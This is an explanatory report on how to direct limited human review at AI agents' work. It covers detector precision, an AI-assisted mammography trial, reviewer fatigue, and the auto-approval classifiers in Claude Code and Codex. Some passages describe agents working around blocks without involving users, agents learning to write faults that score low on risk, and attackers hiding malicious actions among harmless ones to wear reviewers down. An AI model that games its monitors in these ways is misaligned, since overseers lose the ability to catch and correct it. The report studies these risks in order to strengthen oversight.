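The score should combine the chance of an error with its cost and the chance that the reviewer will catch it. Suppose one report has a 30% chance of containing an error that would cost $100, and another has a 5% chance of containing one that would cost $10,000. If the reviewer catches 70% of errors, reading the first report saves $21 on average and reading the second saves $350. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (2026) takes a similar approach, ranking cases by how much a person's opinion is likely to improve the decision. A model's uncertainty is a poor substitute for this measure, because a model can be very unsure about a case where no human opinion would change the decision.

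### Why most alarms are false

Recall is the share of faulty reports that a detector flags. Precision is the share of flagged reports that are faulty. Precision depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of all reports that are faulty (2% in the running example).

Suppose a detector flags 90% of faulty reports and only 5% of sound ones. Out of 200 reports, it flags 3.6 of the four faulty ones and 9.8 of the 196 sound ones, on average. Its recall is 90%, but its precision is only 27%, because there are so many more sound reports for it to get wrong. In general:

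precision = b × r ÷ (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the base rate, r is recall and f is the share of sound items that the detector flags. The table shows the same detector applied to 1,000 items at different base rates.

| Base rate | Real faults flagged | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 25 | 95% |
| 10% | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| 2% | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| 0.1% | 0.9 | 50 | 2% |

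A detector that performs excellently in a test where half the items are faulty may therefore send almost nothing but false alarms in actual use. Overall accuracy hides this problem, because a detector that never flagged anything would still classify 98% of the reports in the example correctly. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends accounting for the number of items people can review when designing the detector, although its author has not measured how much attention this saves.

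*Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) tested 24 models as detectors on 2,643 synthetic agent actions. One of the best models caught 98.2% of the dangerous actions and raised false alarms on 4.8% of the 252 harmless ones. If one real action in 1,000 were dangerous, that model would raise about 48 false alarms for each dangerous action it caught. An agent that took 1,000 actions in an eight-hour day would then interrupt its user about every ten minutes. That one agent would be enough to reach the industrial target for alarms per operator.

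Beno made the rules clearer by adding examples and counterexamples, which helped a lot. Before that, the same model wrongly flagged 30.6% of the harmless actions. Beno works for a vendor, Agent Approve, and the actions were made up, so the model might do worse on real ones.

### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence on prioritization comes from breast cancer screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram, although only about five women in 1,000 have a cancer they can detect. Between April 2021 and December 2022, a trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this procedure or one where an AI system helped decide how many radiologists read each mammogram.

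Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) describe the procedure in the trial's interim report, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. The AI gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each scan scored 1 to 9, and two read each scan scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious spots. The radiologists knew the score from the start but first read each scan without the marks, and they made every final decision.

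Among the first 80,000 women, the new procedure needed 44.3% fewer readings and found 244 cancers, compared with 203 in the standard group. Lång and colleagues estimate that the reduction in readings would save one radiologist 4.6 months of work at 50 scans an hour.

The table shows results for the whole trial. The first four rows come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), and the last two from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

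| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Scan readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Share of all cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The 80.5% and 73.8% are the recall of the whole screening process, including the radiologists. To calculate them, the researchers had to wait for doctors to diagnose the cancers that screening had missed. There were 12% fewer of these cancers with AI, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening would not increase them by more than 20%, and the plausible range, from 35% fewer to 18% more, just met that test.

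The results don't show that prioritization improved detection. Most scans had one reader instead of two, which would normally slightly reduce the number of cancers found. The sorting saved work, but the better detection probably came from the AI's marks and scores. The improvement in detection also varies between studies. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that a trial replacing one of two radiologists with AI found only 4% more cancers, a difference that could be due to chance, and a Korean study of AI support found 13.8% more.

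The interim report also shows how well the scores sorted the scans.

| AI score | Scans | Cancers found | Scans per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

Scans that scored 10 contained 208 of the 244 cancers, a recall of 85%. Their precision was only 7%, but that is 12 times the base rate. If the radiologists had read only the scans that scored 8 or more, they would have read 23% of the total, almost exactly the share of reports that the example reviewer can read. Those scans contained 238 of the cancers, or 98%.

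That figure is too optimistic, because it counts only the cancers that radiologists found. They knew which scans had low scores and may have looked at them less carefully. In an earlier study with the same AI, only 45% of the cancers that appeared between screenings had scored 10. If the same was true in the trial, about 77% of all cancers were in the top group, not 85%. The trial also didn't test what happens when nobody reads the low-scoring scans, since at least one radiologist read every scan.

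### Why agents are harder to rank than mammograms

Mammograms look much alike, and every woman in the trial had the same standard views, taken with one manufacturer's machines. The AI's developers had also trained and tested it on more than 200,000 earlier examinations. By contrast, AI agents may write about suppliers one day and software the next, and a fault could be a wrong sum, an invented source or a missing warning. A new model may also make different mistakes from the one it replaces.

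Doctors can usually find out later whether a woman had cancer. In the trial, tissue samples confirmed the cancers, and two years of follow-up revealed many that screening had missed. An organisation that approves a faulty report may never learn of the fault, so it has much less evidence for training or testing a ranker.

The share of women with breast cancer is also well known and changes slowly, which helps a hospital predict how many scans will need a second reader. But the share of an agent's reports that are faulty is often unknown and could change overnight with a software update.

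Finally, AI agents, unlike tumours, can adapt to the scoring system. If a developer trains an agent to avoid flags, the agent may learn to write faulty reports that get low risk scores. The ranker could then seem to improve while catching a smaller share of the faulty reports.

In the trial's interim analysis, the AI flagged 490 scans as extra high risk, but radiologists called back only 189 of those women, 136 of whom had cancer. Experienced radiologists don't have to follow the AI because they can judge a scan for themselves. A reviewer who has only a one-line request to go on will find it harder to overrule a wrong score.

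### Can too much human review make a system less safe?

A cautious designer might set a low threshold and send people nearly everything. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, argues that this can backfire because each extra request uses up attention that a dangerous one may need later. The paper models how reliable a reviewer is after a given number of requests:

reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, requests so far − C))

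C is the reviewer's capacity. When C is 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes on the first 25 requests. Reliability then falls by two percentage points per request until, after 65 requests, the reviewer catches 20% of dangerous actions.

Suppose 100 requests include one dangerous one, at a random position. If the reviewer sees all 100, their chance of catching it is about 56% under the model. If a detector sends only 25 requests and has a 90% chance of including the dangerous one, the chance of catching it rises to 90%. But if the detector has only a 50% chance of including it, the reviewer should see all 100. So under the model, sending fewer requests helps only if the detector is good enough at choosing them.

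Turan applied the model to 125 coding actions, which a language model and fixed rules had scored for risk. "Escalating" an action means sending it to the reviewer.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions that got through at that share | Dangerous actions that got through if all were escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

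The 64% and 72% are not useful targets for a real system, because Turan deliberately chose difficult cases and labelled 83 of the 125 actions as needing approval or blocking. If only one action in 1,000 were dangerous, the safest share to escalate would probably be much lower.

The study contains no human data. Turan assumed the fatigue curve, was the only person to label the actions, and had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. Turan acknowledges this and describes the peak in safety as a result of the paper's model, not a finding about people. Turan credits the idea of a tiring reviewer to *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026), which also draws its fatigue settings from assumed ranges during training.

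Some human evidence is consistent with the model. The New York clinicians accepted a smaller share of reminders when they received more of them, and Anthropic's testers rejected fewer planted commands late in a session. But those testers missed most of the commands even early on, so the model's assumption that a fresh reviewer is perfect is unrealistic. Nobody has measured how accuracy changes with the number of requests when people review agents' actions, and that relationship determines how many requests are too many.

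Turan also uses the model to study an attacker who hides one malicious action among many harmless ones. If a system escalates 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless ones give the attack a 40% chance of success. If it escalates 26%, the attacker needs more than about 100 before the attack has any chance. With enough harmless actions, the attack succeeds about 80% of the time against either system.

### How coding tools decide what reaches a person

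Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can both approve most of their own actions. They use fixed rules to let low-risk actions through and an AI reviewer to judge the rest. They return to the user only in certain cases.

In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent can read and search files without any check. It can also edit files inside the project folder without one, because the user can see and undo those changes later. A classifier checks other actions, such as running commands, fetching web pages or changing files elsewhere.

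The classifier has two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and errs on the side of blocking. In Anthropic's evaluation, it wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of real cases where an agent had gone too far. The second stage reasons about each flagged action before deciding. That lowers the false alarm rate to the 0.4% reported earlier but raises the miss rate to 17%.

For every 10,000 harmless actions, the first stage would flag 850 and the second would block 40 of those. If the agent also took ten dangerous actions, the classifier would block about eight of them, so five out of six blocks would be false alarms.

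When Claude Code's classifier blocks an action by mistake, the block has little effect on the user, because the classifier sends its reason to the agent, which usually finds another way to do the task. Claude Code returns to manual approval only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, though Anthropic says the agent may also ask the user after a block. The classifier doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so they can't persuade it to approve an action.

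Codex relies more on a sandbox, a restricted environment where the agent can work without approval. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use:

- 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, and nobody reviewed them.
- 720 needed to go outside it, and a second AI agent reviewed each one.
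- The second agent approved 713 of these and refused seven.
- After four of the refusals, the first agent found a safer way to continue. After the other three, it stopped and asked the user.

The user therefore made three decisions instead of 720. In tests with synthetic cases, the AI reviewer refused 90.3% of actions where an agent had gone too far. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex also stops after three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. The user can then let Codex retry a refused action once, but the AI reviewer checks it again and can still refuse.

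OpenAI advises users who get too many harmless requests to adjust the sandbox, for example by adding a folder the agent may write to, before loosening the AI reviewer's rules. For its separate code-review tool, OpenAI accepted slightly lower recall to get fewer false alarms, because people stop using checks that are too noisy.

In both tools, people mostly see the cases where the agent got stuck, which may not be the most dangerous ones. An agent that works around a block may never involve the user, and the user isn't consulted about a dangerous action if the AI reviewer approves it. These designs save a great deal of attention, but they don't direct it to the actions where human judgement would help most.

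### Can users write the rules themselves?

Users could also decide in advance which actions need their approval. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised the simulated day described earlier, in which seven of the 18 actions went too far.

One group approved or rejected every action. For a second group, an AI model approved eight actions and sent the group the other ten, including all seven that went too far. A third group first set four rules by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

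| | Asked about every action | AI chose what to ask | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of requests | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Average time spent | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The rules offered the weakest protection, mainly because most of them only required the agent to ask. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and usually said yes when the agent asked. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 themselves. A "never" rule for private information would have blocked two overreaching actions without stopping any useful ones, but only ten of the 35 participants chose it.

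The researcher recruited some of this group later, without random assignment, but the result was similar among the original participants. After adjustment for the kind and order of the actions, the group with rules blocked overreaching actions at a rate 20 percentage points lower than the group that decided everything, with a plausible range of 8 to 32 points.

The second group's result matters more for prioritization, because accurate ranking doesn't help much if reviewers then approve the overreaching actions it finds. The AI model had perfect recall and 70% precision, far better than could be expected of a real system, yet people still approved 46% of the overreaching actions it sent them.

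However, some of these approvals may have been reasonable. One overreaching action was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, and 84% of the second group approved it. Without that action, their approval rate drops to 40%. The participants also had no real money or private messages at stake.

### 47 reports chosen by a ranker

In the running example, suppose the ranker puts 80% of the faulty reports in the top 47. The reviewer reads those 47 in full and notices 70% of the faults in them:

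4 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 2.24 faults a day

That is more than three times the 0.66 they would catch by reading 47 randomly chosen reports. The total depends directly on the ranker's recall.

| Faulty reports in the top 47 | Caught | Read but missed | Never read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23.5% (random choice) | 0.66 | 0.28 | 3.06 |
| 50% | 1.40 | 0.60 | 2.00 |
| 80% | 2.24 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| 100% | 2.80 | 1.20 | 0 |

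A reviewer catches as many faults with ranking as with summaries when the ranker's recall equals the share of faults that leave a sign in the summary. If half of the faults do, the reviewer catches 1.4 a day from summaries, so ranking is better if its recall is above 50%. If the summaries are dense enough to slow the reviewer to 200 words per minute, the reviewer catches only 1.2 a day, and ranking is better if its recall is above 43%.

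A recall of 80% is less demanding than it sounds, because the reviewer has time for many false alarms. The top 47 would contain 3.2 faulty reports and 43.8 sound ones, so the ranker could wrongly flag 22% of all the sound reports and the reviewer could still read everything it flagged in the four hours. The mammography AI did better than this with a similar share of scans. There is less evidence for written work. The best AI system in Litvak's test found 71% of the planted errors, but its false-alarm rate is unknown.

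Ranking would also raise the share of reports that are faulty, from 2% overall to almost 7% in the top 47. People tend to miss fewer targets when targets are more common, so the reviewer might catch more than 70%. But a reviewer who knows that the riskiest reports come first may pay less attention to the later ones. Showing the 47 in random order would avoid this, as long as the reviewer has time to finish them all.

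### The faults nobody sees

The main objection to prioritization is that no person ever sees what the ranker misses. In the example, this is 0.8 faulty reports a day, or 16 in 20 working days. These reports probably have similar faults. A ranker that can't recognise invented sources will keep giving low scores to reports that contain them. The reviewer will have no reason to suspect this, and may even conclude that agents no longer invent sources.

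The automatic approval tools have the same weakness. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could do harm inside the sandbox, which the AI reviewer does not check, or make a dangerous request look harmless. They recommend other kinds of monitoring for such cases.

The usual reply is to check some of the low-scoring items at random. Suppose the reviewer uses five of the day's 47 readings, or about 25 minutes, for reports from outside the top group. Only about one in 190 of those reports is faulty, so the checks would catch one fault every 55 working days. To make room for them, the reviewer would skip the five lowest-ranked reports in the top group, which could reduce the number of faults caught by up to 0.24 a day, though probably by much less if the ranker is good.

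Random checks are therefore a poor way to catch faults, but they can show whether the ranker works. In 60 working days, the reviewer would check 300 low-scoring reports. On average, they would find about one fault if the ranker's recall is 80%, and about four if the ranker is no better than chance. Finding none would be good evidence that the ranker beats chance, but finding two or three would be very weak evidence either way.

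An organisation could learn more from each check by choosing which tasks to check. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) studies how to divide a fixed number of human checks between several tasks when nobody knows at first where the AI is least reliable. The method uses early results to decide where to check next. In one comparison, it needed up to 22.7% fewer checks than an even split to estimate the answers as accurately, but in another it needed only up to 4.5% fewer. The larger saving would, at best, shorten the 60 days to about 46.

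The organisation could also test the ranker by planting faults in 100 reports, mixing a few of these reports into each day's batch and counting how many reach the top 47. This is faster than random checks and takes almost none of the reviewer's time, but it only covers the kinds of fault that somebody thought to plant, whereas random checks can reveal kinds that nobody expected.
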